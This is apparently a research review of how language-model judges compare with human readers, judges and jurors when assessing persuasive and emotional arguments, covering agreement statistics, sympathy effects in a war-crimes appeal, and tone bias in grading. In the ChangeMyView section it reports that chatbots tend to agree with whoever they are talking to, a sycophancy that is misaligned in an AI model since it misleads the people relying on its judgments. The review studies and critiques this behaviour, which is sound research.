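A majority in 78% of comparisons is weak evidence of agreement, because guessing could produce nearly as many. If five readers chose at random among three equally likely answers, at least three would agree 63% of the time. If they chose "equal" only one time in ten and split the rest evenly between the two arguments, at least three would agree 82% of the time, more often than the real readers did. Unanimity is better evidence, since guessing would produce it in only about 1% of comparisons in the first case and 4% in the second. The readers therefore shared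 some judgments, but for many comparisons the label depends on one person's vote.

This matters most for the effect of emotion, because each of those labels comes from two majority votes. If readers split three to two for Gideon in the original comparison and two to three after the rewrite, the label records that emotion helped, even though only one reader in five may have changed their mind, perhaps for no reason. No model could predict such labels reliably, even if it modeled the readers well.

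Chen and Eger report an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.469 for convincingness, but only for the two readers in each group of five who agreed most. Five readers form ten pairs, and the highest agreement among them will be high partly by luck, especially over only 20 comparisons.

The experiment doesn't measure human performance on the same scale as the models' scores. We could do this by comparing each reader's answers with the majority of the other four and computing macro F1. GPT-4o would be about as good as a person if readers scored 0.45, but far worse if they scored 0.70. Chen and Eger have published their data, so this would be easy to calculate.

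### A model that sided with the majority

A later study looks much more favourable to models. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) developed a method for generating varied arguments and used GPT-5-mini to judge them. To check its judgments, they took 50 pairs of arguments for a total ban on single-use plastics and asked 288 people to choose the more persuasive argument in ten pairs each, with no option to call the two equal. GPT-5-mini agreed with the human majority in 72% of pairs, while two people agreed only 56% of the time.

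These figures are not directly comparable. The 72% is agreement with the majority among about 58 people, which smooths out individual quirks, while the 56% is agreement with one other person.

Bamberger and colleagues also give a closer comparison, though they emphasize it less. On average, 65.2% of people sided with the majority. The model agreed with the majority in 72% of pairs, where 65.2% of people were on its side, and disagreed in 28%, where 34.8% were. We can therefore estimate that it agreed with a single person 0.72 × 0.652 + 0.28 × 0.348, or about 57%, of the time.

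| Judge | Agreement with one other person | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 56% | 65% |
| GPT-5-mini | about 57% | 72% |

The estimate assumes that majorities were the same size whether or not the model agreed with them. They were somewhat larger when it agreed, so the true figure should be a little higher. Even so, the 16-point lead shrinks to a point or two in one column and 7 points in the other. With only 50 pairs, the 72% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so the 7-point lead could easily be due to chance.

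The researchers also found that in 84.1% of cases, the model agreed with the rest of the group at least as often as a person they had left out. This includes ties, which occur whenever the model and the person choose the same argument. A judge who tossed a coin would tie half the time and do better than the person in about another 17% of cases, for a total of 67%. A second person would reach about 78%. The model's 84% is better than either, but by less than one might expect from the number alone.

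GPT-5-mini agreed with people about these arguments roughly as well as a typical person did, and perhaps slightly better. This is a better result than Chen and Eger found for any of their eleven models. It may reflect progress, since GPT-5-mini is newer than all of them. But its task was also easier to score well on, because it had two possible answers instead of three and each label was based on the judgments of many more people.

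It provides little evidence about emotional appeals, however. A language model wrote all the arguments, they concerned one topic, and nobody varied how emotional they were. Length alone predicted 48% of the variation in GPT-5-mini's scores for arguments on this topic. If people also tend to prefer longer arguments, a model could agree with them fairly often for that reason, even if it could not predict how they react to appeals to pity or fear.

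### The same mistake in other fields

Comparisons like 72% against 56% are common in research on model judges. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed three studies in which people and models rated computer code or descriptions of it. These studies weren't about persuasion, but the statistical problem is the same.

One study looked at commit messages, the short notes programmers write to describe a change to their code. Six people rated how well each message explained the reason for the change. On the 200 messages the raters disagreed about most, GPT-4 agreed with the median rating more closely (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63) than the raters agreed with one another (0.40).

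He and colleagues then gave people the same advantage by comparing each rater with the median of the other five, and found an agreement of 0.57. This reduced the model's lead from about 0.24 to 0.06, which was no longer statistically significant.

A second problem arises when researchers select items on which particular raters disagreed. This lowers those raters' scores, but not the score of a judge who had no part in the selection. To measure the effect, He and colleagues put a person in the model's place. On summaries of code over which two raters disagreed, a third person outscored them by 0.48 for one programming language and 0.39 for another. GPT-4-turbo, scored in the same way, outscored them by only 0.26 and 0.30. A model can therefore outscore people on controversial items without any special ability.

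With the fairer comparison, people scored higher than the models from the original studies in all nine overall tests, though the difference was not statistically significant in two. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better. They fell short even on items that people agreed about. For summaries that all three raters had given the same content score, the newer models' agreement with that score was between 0.52 and 0.68, well below 1.

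It is unknown whether the same is true of arguments. The study by Bamberger and colleagues suggests that models may do better on arguments, though possibly only because people do worse on them.

### Predicting who changed their mind

Unlike the outside judges in the studies described so far, the people in the ChangeMyView study by Chen and colleagues judged arguments aimed at them. Each label records whether a reply changed the poster's mind. The collection covers 2,262 posts.

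By design, half of the replies succeeded, so random guessing would be right half the time. With labels split this evenly, kappa is twice the accuracy minus one. The models' kappas ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, so GPT-4o-mini was right about 54% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 59%.

The models were wrong about equally often but in very different ways. The table shows results for three models playing the poster, and for one of the three also playing an outside observer. The acceptance rates and kappas can be calculated from the two error rates, which are shares of all replies.

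| Model and role | Replies accepted | Successful replies rejected | Unsuccessful replies accepted | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7, poster | 32.5% | 30.9% | 13.4% | 0.11 |
| MiniMax-M2.5, poster | 50.1% | 21.7% | 21.8% | 0.13 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, poster | 79.6% | 8.0% | 37.6% | 0.09 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, observer | 20.4% | 38.2% | 8.6% | 0.06 |

MiniMax-M2.5 is a real example of the calculation at the start of this section. It accepted 50.1% of the replies, almost exactly the share that succeeded, but was wrong about 43.5% of them. Its acceptance rate alone would have made it look like an excellent stand-in for the posters. It was also the least stable model, giving the same verdict in all three runs for only 58.5% of replies.

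A model's verdicts may have little to do with the arguments. For example, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite accepted four in five replies when judging as the poster but one in five when judging as an observer, and it gave the same verdict in both roles on only 41% of replies. GLM-4.7, which rejected most replies in either role, gave the same verdict in both on 90%.

All eight models were stricter as observers than when playing the poster. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because chatbots generally tend to agree with whoever they are talking to, so a model playing the poster gives in to an argument addressed to it. They point out that people tend to make the opposite error and consider others easier to persuade than themselves. The explanation is plausible, but the study had no human observers whose predictions could be compared with the models'.

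### Where the models and the posters differ

Some features of the text were linked to success in opposite ways for people and models. Replies that shared few words with the original post were more likely to persuade the posters (odds ratio 1.15, where 1 means no relation) but less likely to persuade the models (0.91). Confident words such as "certainly" were linked to success only with people. The models were less likely to accept replies with many words such as "we" and "our", which made no clear difference to people. Whether the post was about facts, values or policy had no consistent effect on agreement between people and models.

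These correlations are weak and don't establish causation. A reply with new vocabulary may raise a consideration that the poster had overlooked, which is a good reason to change their mind. The same consideration might affect a model less because it appeared many times in the model's training data, but we can't tell from this study.

There is even less evidence on emotion. The models accepted purely emotional replies less often than the posters did, by 17 points, but there were only about 60 such replies. The margin of error for the human figure is about 12 points either way, so the gap is probably not due to chance. But the result depends on GPT-5.1 having classified the replies correctly. If it labeled just 1% of the more than 1,500 replies that combine emotion with logical argument as purely emotional, about 16 of the 60 would be in the wrong group.

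The gap reversed for replies that combined emotion with the writer's credibility, but there were at most about 85 of these (1.4% of replies). A 6-point difference in a group that small could well be due to chance. The reversal is more reliable for the roughly 900 replies that used all three of Aristotle's means of persuasion, so it would be wrong to say that the models discount emotion in general.

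These are all rates, and even equal rates would not show that the models accepted the same replies as the posters. Chen and colleagues compare acceptance rates for each kind of appeal, but they report item-level agreement only for the whole collection and for types of claim. Nobody seems to have measured whether models and people agree about which emotional appeals work.

### Why the models agree with one another

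The eight models agreed with each other more than with the posters, with kappas from 0.190 to 0.548. Chen and colleagues see this as a sign that language models share a way of judging. That may be right, since the models learned from similar text and had similar training afterwards.

Another possible explanation is that the models all had the same information, a post and a reply, while the posters also had their own memories, moods and reasons for caring about the subject, most of which they never wrote down. Any group of judges who go by the text alone might agree with one another more than with the 2,262 posters. Researchers could test this by asking five people to predict the posters' reactions and checking whether they show the same pattern.

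A kappa of 0.178 between GPT-5.5 and a single poster looks poor on the usual scale, but agreement between people was about as low in two other studies, which are a rough guide to what to expect. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.118 among the people who judged arguments about plastics. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, collected seven judgments on each of 1,386 pairs of excerpts from political debates and found an alpha of 0.188.

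The comparison is loose, because choosing the better of two arguments is different from predicting whether somebody will change their mind. The ChangeMyView labels are also noisy, because a reply counts as a failure if the poster changed their mind only after further discussion with its author, and partial and complete changes of mind count the same. The low kappas are therefore good evidence that these models can't tell from the text which replies will succeed, but weak evidence that people could do better. Models might do better with more information about the poster, but that is a separate question about predicting how individuals respond.

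### Human disagreement as a limit

Disagreement among people lowers the best score a model can achieve. Suppose that in every pair of arguments, 60% of readers prefer one, and that a panel of five random readers decides the label by majority vote. The panel would choose the more popular argument about 68% of the time, so a perfect model, which always picks that argument, would match only about 68% of the labels. A second panel of five would agree with the first on about 57%.

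Larger panels of readers raise the highest accuracy a model can reach in predicting the majority's judgment, but even a perfect model would match a randomly chosen reader only 60% of the time.

If disagreement among people is the main obstacle, models should do worst on the texts that divide people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that, in studies where people and models sorted texts into categories, models agreed with people much less on texts that divided the human coders. The models also disagreed more with one another on those texts. The researchers infer that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts or instructions rather than from errors peculiar to models.

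That inference is reasonable but incomplete. Even a perfect model would often disagree with a given person about divisive texts, so lower agreement on those texts is weak evidence about the model. A better test is whether models agree with people as much as people agree with each other, and on subjective criteria they may not. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares five models with three people who rated the same answers to questions about culture. On the quality of the answers, the average correlation between a model and a person was 0.418, or 88% of the correlation between two people. On two more subjective criteria, people agreed less with each other, and the correlation between a model and a person was only 58% and 66% of that lower level.

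Robinson and colleagues attribute their low alpha to the subjectivity of persuasiveness, not to noise. But alpha can't distinguish differences of taste from carelessness, because both lower it. The researchers could have told the two apart by asking the raters to judge the same excerpts again some weeks later and checking whether they gave the same answers.

Conclusions about groups of arguments can be reliable even when agreement about particular arguments is low. Robinson and colleagues report that their ranking of 22 debaters, human and artificial, was highly stable despite the disagreement over single excerpts. With 42 judgments for every pair of debaters, individual differences largely average out. A model judge could likewise rank debaters well while often disagreeing with people about single exchanges, as long as its errors didn't favour one kind of debater. If it consistently undervalued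 emotional speakers, for example, more comparisons would make the ranking look more certain without correcting it.

For emotional arguments, the most useful comparisons would be those on which people are unanimous. The 2025 experiment had about 100 of these, enough for a first look. If GPT-4o or a newer model agreed with all five readers on nearly all of them, most of its low score would be due to comparisons that divide people. If it often chose the argument that all five found less convincing, human disagreement could not explain those errors, and examining them might show whether emotion contributed.

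## Sympathy and emotional wording in court cases and grading

There is no correct answer to how convincing an argument is, but other judgments have rules about what may be considered. A court deciding what a crime consists of should not answer differently because the defendant is likeable, and a grader comparing two solutions to an arithmetic problem should ignore which writer sounds sad. If emotion changes the verdict in such a task, the change is easier to call a bias.

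### A war-crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a case that US federal judges had decided in an experiment. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn designed the experiment and published results for 31 judges in 2016 and 91 students in 2024.

The case is a modified version of the trial of Momčilo Perišić, the highest-ranking officer in the Yugoslav army, before the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. His army had supported Bosnian Serb forces that attacked Muslim civilians, and the trial court convicted him of aiding and abetting their crimes. The appeal depended on whether an accomplice must have "specifically directed" the help towards the crimes, or whether it is enough to have helped substantially while knowing about them.

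Participants took the role of an appeal judge and decided whether to uphold the conviction. Spamann and Klöhn varied two things:

- **Sympathy.** The defendant was either Ante Horvat, a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.
- **Precedent.** Participants received one of two real decisions by the tribunal's appeal judges. One holds that specific direction is not required, which supports the conviction. The other holds that it is, which supports reversing it.

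The precedents were persuasive rather than binding, so a judge could depart from them but needed a reason. The defendant's behavior after the war has no obvious bearing on what the crime requires. If the verdicts on Horvat and Vuković differ because one man seems more sympathetic, that is a sympathy effect.

Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences and regression results in the paper.

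| Defendant | Precedent supports | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat (sympathetic) | conviction | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | conviction | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Horvat (sympathetic) | reversal | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | reversal | 88% | 61% | 72% |

When the precedent supported Horvat's conviction, GPT-4o upheld it every time, while most of the judges reversed it. Across both precedents, the judges upheld 56% of Horvat's convictions and 93% of Vuković's. GPT-4o upheld 90% and 84%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o responded to precedent, upholding 98% of the convictions that the precedent supported and 76% of the others. The students responded to it more strongly.

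The judges' sympathy effect depends on very few people. The percentages fit groups of six to ten judges, so the 40% probably means four judges out of ten. Nearly all of the effect comes from that one group, since the judges treated the two defendants almost alike when the precedent supported reversal. They also upheld Horvat's conviction twice as often when the precedent was against it as when it was in its favour, which neither sympathy nor respect for precedent can explain. Posner and Saran suspect that this oddity is due to the small sample. If so, the small sample may also account for some of the sympathy effect.

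Posner and Saran acknowledge that the 100 runs of GPT-4o are samples from one model rather than 100 separate judges. They gave each run a fixed random seed, a number meant to make the model's output repeatable, but 24 of the 100 verdicts changed when they repeated the experiment with the same seeds. About 20 would have changed if the seeds had no effect.

Horvat and Vuković also differ in nationality, so a judge may have reacted to that rather than to their remorse. Remorse may also have some legal relevance, because a judge could take it as a sign that the defendant never had criminal intent, though no judge gave this reason.

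None of the three groups mentioned sympathy when they explained their verdicts, so the judges' written reasons did not reveal that the defendant's character had affected their decisions. GPT-4o's explanations cited precedent in 99% of cases, compared with 61% for the judges and 63% for the students.

### Attempts to make GPT-4o respond to sympathy

Posner and Saran then tried to bring GPT-4o's decisions closer to the judges' by changing its instructions. When they asked it to predict how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction, it answered 18 for three versions of the case and 17 for the fourth.

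Next they told GPT-4o to take the defendant's character into account because real judges often do. Its explanations then mentioned Horvat's reconciliation work but did not treat it as an excuse for his crimes, and sympathy still did not affect its verdicts. The verdicts moved slightly closer to the judges' on average, but only because GPT-4o now ignored precedent, as the judges had.

GPT-4o could describe other ways of judging. Posner and Saran gave it Lon Fuller's *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers* (1949), in which five fictional judges disagree about whether to convict trapped cavers who killed and ate a companion. GPT-4o predicted that two of these judges would uphold Horvat's conviction, two would reverse it and one would not decide. But when it had to decide Horvat's case itself, using each judge's legal philosophy in turn, it upheld the conviction every time. When told to be a legal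 realist, it used policy arguments to defend the rule it was already applying.

Only one prompt, which had GPT-4o assess as a legal scholar whether the trial court was right, produced a sympathy effect (p = 0.012). GPT-4o agreed more often with the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, while the judges upheld the conviction of the unsympathetic one more often. Posner and Saran write that this result brought GPT-4o closer to the judges "in a critical way", although the effect runs in the opposite direction and they call such an effect "reversed" when they find it in another model. The average difference from the judges that they report also did not shrink, at 0.22 compared with 0.21 in the original experiment. Since they tested about six prompts, there was a roughly 7% chance that at least one would give so low a p-value by luck.

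### Newer models and a second case

The trial judgment was about 229,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and GPT-4o can take in only 128,000 at a time. Posner and Saran therefore had it summarize the judgment and the precedent first. They later repeated the experiment with other models, four of which could read everything in full. They ran each of these four at two settings for randomness:

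| Model | Sympathy effect, lower randomness | Sympathy effect, higher randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | none | none |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | opposite to the judges | none |
| Llama 4 Scout | same direction as the judges | same direction as the judges |
| GPT-4.1 | none | same direction as the judges |

None of the runs with summaries showed a sympathy effect. Posner and Saran suggest that the cues were subtle and that the summaries probably removed them, but their own description of the materials makes this unlikely. The details about the defendant's character appeared only in the statement of facts and the two sides' briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word. The trial judgment was the same for both men apart from the name and, for Horvat, the nationality. GPT-4o also discussed Horvat's reconciliation work when told to consider sympathy, so it had picked up on the cues. If anything,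 they should have been easier to notice next to a summary than hundreds of pages of judgment. The mixed results more likely reflect differences between models, or chance.

Sympathy swayed some models in the same direction as the judges, but under different conditions. Posner and Saran note that the newer models almost always upheld a conviction that the precedent supported, and that sympathy mattered mostly when the precedent supported reversal. Sympathy affected the judges mostly when the precedent supported upholding the conviction.

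Twelve of the 14 additional runs were closer to the students than to the judges, though not always close to the students. Gemini 3 Pro's rates, for example, differed from the students' by an average of 33 percentage points and from the judges' by about 60.

In later work, Posner and Saran replicated an experiment about a car accident, in which 61 professional judges decided which US state's law governed the damages. The models mostly followed the law and again ignored sympathy. But neither sympathy nor the law influenced the human judges in this case. The evidence that models are less influenced by sympathy than judges therefore comes from one case and 31 people.

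### Whether a good judge ignores sympathy

Legal formalists think that judges should apply the rules to the facts and consider nothing else. By that standard, GPT-4o did better than the judges. Formalists can also cite a 2018 study of bail by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, which Posner and Saran discuss. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee, but many judges also considered the seriousness of the crime and public safety. A statistical model that predicted that risk could have cut jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime.

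Legal realists reply that no set of rules foresees every case, and that good judges depart from a rule when it would lead to an absurd or unjust result. They see a judge who never does so as seriously flawed. Posner and Saran lean towards the realists. They argue mainly that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals, because it decided like the students and nobody thinks students are better judges than professionals.

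This argument is weak because people who are worse at a job overall may still be better at one part of it. A learner may be a less safe driver than someone with experience and yet check the mirrors more often. Most of what makes professionals better judges, such as foreseeing how a ruling will work in practice, had little to do with whether Horvat and Vuković received the same treatment.

Realism is also a poor defence of the sympathy effect. A realist might reverse Horvat's conviction because a broad rule would deter states from giving legitimate military aid to allies, but that reason applies equally to Vuković. A realist would have to defend using remorse to decide what the crime consists of, rather than how long the sentence should be. A thorough realist could answer that judges are right to use whatever legal question is before them to reach a just result for a particular person. However,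 none of the judges said they were doing this, and parties cannot challenge reasoning that judges do not disclose.

The judges' silence may also explain GPT-4o's behaviour. Posner and Saran suspect that the model learned the official account of judging because most texts about the law give that account. A model that copied the judges completely would have to decide partly on sympathy and then justify the verdict with legal reasons alone. Posner and Saran doubt that any democracy would accept such a judge.

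A judge that ignores sympathy may still be too easily swayed by an advocate. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, had 20 model configurations decide 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed. Four language models of differing ability wrote the arguments, each sometimes for one side and sometimes for the other. The stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the advocate's quality made no difference. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to over 90% of cases. A better argument can contain better reasons, so this is not necessarily a bias, but a party with a weak advocate had little chance before some of these judges.

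### Simulated jurors and a defendant's statement

Jurors have good reason to listen to the defendant because they must decide what happened. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) studied how a defendant's statement changes the verdicts of language models playing jurors.

GPT-5.4 wrote 500 controversial criminal cases, each with two alternative defendants, one who fitted a social stereotype and one who contradicted it. For example, the defendant might be poor in one version of a case and rich in the other. GPT-5.4 also wrote a statement of about 15 sentences for each defendant, meant to move the jury, justify the act, express remorse or do several of these. A practising lawyer checked the cases and statements. Twenty models then played 12 jurors, from very conservative to very liberal, and chose a verdict from a list of charges, both with and without the statement. The lawyer's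 scale for the severity of the charges ran from 0 (not guilty) to 15.

Between 68% and 86% of verdicts stayed the same after the statement, depending on the model. The average verdict became harsher for 15 of the 20 models. The changes were small, from 0.55 points more lenient for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.59 points harsher for Qwen3.

Wu also asked 12 people in the US without legal training to judge 25 of the cases before and after reading the statement. The table compares their verdicts with those of four models on the same cases.

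| Juror | More lenient | Harsher | Unchanged | Average change in severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.3% | 16.5% | 70.2% | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.2% | 5.5% | 78.3% | −0.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10.3% | 15.2% | 74.5% | +0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.7% | 17.2% | 76.2% | +0.87 |
| Qwen3 | 11.0% | 21.7% | 67.3% | +0.92 |

On these cases, 16 of the 20 models became harsher on average, as the people did. Wu presents this as evidence that the models and people reason similarly, but it shows at most an aggregate match, because Wu does not report whether they changed their verdicts in the same cases. People's harsher changes were only about 3 percentage points more common than their lenient ones, and with 12 participants this difference could be due to chance. Each person also judged both versions in turn and could remember the first verdict, while the models judged the versions separately.

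People who gave a harsher verdict most often said that the defendant's remorse sounded like an admission of guilt, and some models gave similar explanations. This may not be emotional bias. If a woman accused of stabbing her partner tells the jury that she "reacted", her statement is evidence about who did it. Gemini 3 Flash acquitted a woman accused of concealing a murder weapon after she explained that she had feared retaliation against her family, which may be a legal defence. Every statement in the experiment mixes emotion with such information. A control statement that made the same claims in plain language would show how much of the change in verdicts is due to emotion.

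Wu separated the influences using the lawyer's ratings of how moving and how remorseful each statement was. More moving statements led to more lenient verdicts in a modest majority of models. Remorse led to more lenient verdicts in some models and harsher ones in a few, but made no clear difference in half of them. Among the people, moving statements were associated with more lenient verdicts and remorse with harsher ones, though the evidence for both was fairly weak.

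The match between the defendant's background and the juror's politics had a more reliable effect. In most models, the statement helped the defendant more when the two matched. Conservative jurors were also generally harsher than liberal ones. But Wu's instructions encouraged both effects by telling the model that its "role background may affect your decision". They also told it to pay special attention to the defendant's speech. The results therefore don't show how much a model would favour a defendant without such instructions.

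### Sympathy for victims and respect for status

Sympathy can also distort how people see a victim. In the virtuous victim effect, people judge someone as more moral just because another person has wronged them. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested five models with a story about Lucia, a student who lends her iPad to a classmate. In one version the classmate returns it, and in the other the classmate breaks it. Lucia does the same thing in both, so her character should get the same rating.

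All five models rated Lucia higher when she was a victim, by 0.5 to 1.9 points on a nine-point scale (about 1.1 on average). In an earlier study, people's ratings rose by 0.5. The effect therefore seems larger in the models, but the comparison is rough because the people read a different story.

A second story tested how models rate a sexual assault victim who had at first consented to intimacy. In the earlier study, people raised their ratings of moral character less for such victims than for victims who had not consented at first. Liu reports that none of the models penalized prior consent, but only two models rated both victims, and the rest refused to rate at least one. Those two models gave each victim 9 out of 9, so they could not have rated the victim who had at first consented higher than the other.

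Liu also examined the halo effect, in which one favourable trait affects unrelated judgments. This is a reaction to status rather than an emotional appeal, but it too can make a party's image change a verdict. Liu asked each model for the following judgments, aiming for ten valid answers per version, and took the human figures from earlier research.

| What varied | Judgment | Five models | People |
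|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige of a company accused of discrimination | Compensation owed | 1.6 to 3.1 times as much for the prestigious company | 3 times as much |
| Doctor or receptionist accused of embezzlement | Prison sentence | from 3 months shorter to 13 months longer for the doctor | 8 months longer |
| State university or Yale as the expert's employer | Likelihood of a death sentence, out of 10 | 0.1 to 0.6 higher with the state university | 1.5 higher |

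Claude Sonnet 4 gave no valid answers in the last two tests, so those rows cover four models. Only the result for experts is clearly smaller in the models than in people. The difference in compensation may also be legitimate, since a prestigious company is probably rich and a small award is less likely to deter a rich company. The human figure for compensation comes from real lawsuits, which differ in many ways besides the company's reputation.

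The answers also varied widely when the text stayed the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards in the discrimination case ranged from $20 million to $325 million. With ten answers per version, one extreme award can change the average a lot, so some of the differences between the models are probably noise.

### Emotional tone in graded answers

Researchers measure sentiment bias in grading by rewriting an answer in an emotional tone and checking whether the verdict changes. CALM, a set of twelve bias tests for model judges that Jiayi Ye and colleagues published in 2025, includes a test of this kind. In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues ran that test on seven language models and eight typed decision models, which return only a probability for each permitted verdict.

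The test has 150 questions from mathematics and science, each with two answers. Both answers reach the correct result, but the clearer, more coherent one counts as better. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote each answer in four tones (cheerful, sad, angry and fearful) without changing its conclusion. An angry solution to a problem about the price of two cars begins, "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" The judge then compares the rewritten answer with the original version of the other answer.

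The measure of bias again excludes the changes that repetition alone would cause. Lukassen and colleagues report a bias only if the remaining changes clearly exceed 5 in 100. The first column of figures gives these remaining changes for each judge, and the other columns show how often the judge chose the better answer.

| Judge | Extra changes per 100 | Original answers | Emotional tone on better answer | Emotional tone on worse answer |
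|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Typed decision models** | | | | |
| Jev 1.13 | 37 | 100% | 27% | 100% |
| Kev 4B | 39 | 99% | 22% | 100% |
| Tev1 4B | 25 | 99% | 47% | 100% |
| Solar Decide | 24 | 96% | 49% | 98% |
| D1 | 35 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Perplexity Decider | 29 | 100% | 41% | 100% |
| Clef | 29 | 100% | 42% | 100% |
| Clef Flash | 27 | 91% | 46% | 97% |
| **Language models** | | | | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17 | 87% | 71% | 82% |
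| GPT-4o | 30 | 99% | 38% | 99% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 38 | 94% | 18% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29 | 97% | 42% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31 | 98% | 38% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 35 | 97% | 27% | 99% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35 | 99% | 30% | 99% |

All 15 judges were biased by this standard, and the bias was against emotional wording. Adding emotion to the worse answer changed very few choices, because nearly all of the judges already preferred the better one. Adding it to the better answer made most judges choose the worse answer more than half the time. The first column understates this effect because about half of the rewrites were of worse answers. Jev's 37 extra changes per 100, for example, are the average of about 73 when the better answer was emotional and almost none when the worse one was.

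A cheerful tone changed the fewest verdicts. The typical language model from 2026 kept 56% of its verdicts when the better answer was given a cheerful tone, but only 20% to 25% when the tone was angry, sad or fearful.

Newer models were no better at ignoring tone. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest and least accurate judge, was the least affected, while GPT-6.1 Sol was among the most affected. But in Saim and Jiang's study of moral situations, stronger models reacted less to emotion. A model can evidently discount a narrator's feelings when judging an act and still mark down a math solution for emotional language.

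Whether this dislike is a bias depends on what the judges had to assess. Their instructions were to ignore the order and length of the answers, and did not mention tone. The judges also had to decide which answer was more helpful, and an answer that insults the reader is arguably less helpful. Since both answers were correct, no judge accepted a wrong result because of its tone. Tone should count for a company that is choosing replies to customers, but not for a teacher who wants to know only whether the mathematics is right and clearly explained.

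Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that the rewrites may also have made the answers less clear. The two original answers differed mainly in clarity, so even a small loss could justify a different verdict. One sign of this is that some rewrites changed nearly every language model's verdict and others almost none. The original answers were not always neutral in tone either; one of the worse ones concludes that "the pen's a dollar, dude". A fair test would need rewrites that people had rated as equally clear, and people's own verdicts on the same pairs. Without those, the results show that model judges react strongly to emotional rewrites, but not that they react more strongly than teachers would.

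Checking only the uncertain verdicts would miss many of those affected by emotional tone, because tone also changed many confident ones. This check works for most of the other biases in the study. Across those tests, the typed models changed 30% of the verdicts they had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. A second model judge is also an unreliable check because it would often make the same change. When tone changed the verdict of a typed model or a 2026 language model, it also changed the verdict of a judge of the other kind in about 75% of cases, compared with 12% when the first verdict stayed the same. A safer precaution is to have a person check that a plain and an emotional version of the same answer receive the same mark.

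## Whether models can predict what one person will find convincing

To predict what one person will find convincing, a model needs information about that person and has to use it well. Jo Gideon's speech about stolen pets, for example, may persuade a listener who has lost a dog and annoy one who thinks Parliament has better things to do. The majority labels in Chen and Eger's 2025 experiment don't distinguish between these two listeners, and the ChangeMyView study gave its models no information about the posters beyond their posts.

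### Why the same argument moves people differently

People differ in what they find convincing partly because of the beliefs and goals they have before they hear an argument. *Trust Me, I Can Convince You* (Greschner, Weber and Klinger, 2025) cites work by Esin Durmus and Claire Cardie in which people's prior beliefs predicted persuasion better than the language of the argument did. To illustrate the role of goals, the paper gives the example of a worker in the bottle industry who hears an argument for banning plastic bottles and fears losing a job. The fear makes the argument less convincing to that worker, whatever its merits.

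Appraisal theories in psychology hold that an emotion depends on how a person evaluates an event, for example whether it is pleasant, whether it threatens something they want, who is responsible and whether they can cope with it. Anna Firth's figure of seven dogs stolen a day may frighten an owner who lets a dog out every evening, because the danger seems close and hard to control. Someone without pets may judge that the thefts don't affect them, and feel mild pity or nothing.

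Personality may also affect what a person finds convincing. Lukin, Anand and colleagues (2017), in *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder*, measured the personalities of 637 online workers with a ten-item questionnaire. Participants gave their view on a topic such as the death penalty before and after reading about it. Some read a balanced summary, and others read a short exchange from an internet forum that earlier readers had rated as strongly factual or strongly emotional.

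The emotional and factual exchanges changed people's views by about the same amount, and the balanced summaries changed them more. Lukin and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict whether a reader's view would shift strongly in one direction, strongly in the other, or not much. Adding the five personality traits to the information about the reader's prior view raised the classifier's F1 from 0.44 to 0.56 for emotional exchanges. The gain was much smaller for factual exchanges (0.46 to 0.49) and balanced summaries (0.51 to 0.52).

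Lukin and colleagues conclude that open, conscientious and agreeable people are more convinced by emotional arguments, but the classifier's results don't quite show this. If knowing a reader's openness improves the predictions, openness is related to the reader's response, but the improvement alone doesn't show whether open people are easier or harder to persuade. The classifier's accuracy on emotional exchanges also rose only from 53% to 56%.

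### Readers' own appraisals

Greschner, Weber and Klinger's ContArgA collection contains 4,000 individual judgments of 800 short arguments, five for each. Participants imagined a speaker stepping up to the microphone at a town-hall meeting. They then reported their emotions, rated how convincing the argument was and answered 15 questions about how they appraised it. They also gave their stance on the topic, age, gender and education, and completed a personality questionnaire.

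The five readers of an argument often disagreed about how convincing it was. One argument links bottled water to diseases including cancer. The reader who mainly felt fear rated it 4 out of 5, the two who mainly felt guilt or surprise gave it a 2, and the two who mainly felt anger or trust gave it a 1. Across the whole collection, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was only 0.06 for convincingness. Greschner and colleagues argue that this reflects real differences between people, which they had set out to capture. That is plausible, but nobody judged the same argument twice, so some of the disagreement may be due to carelessness or chance.

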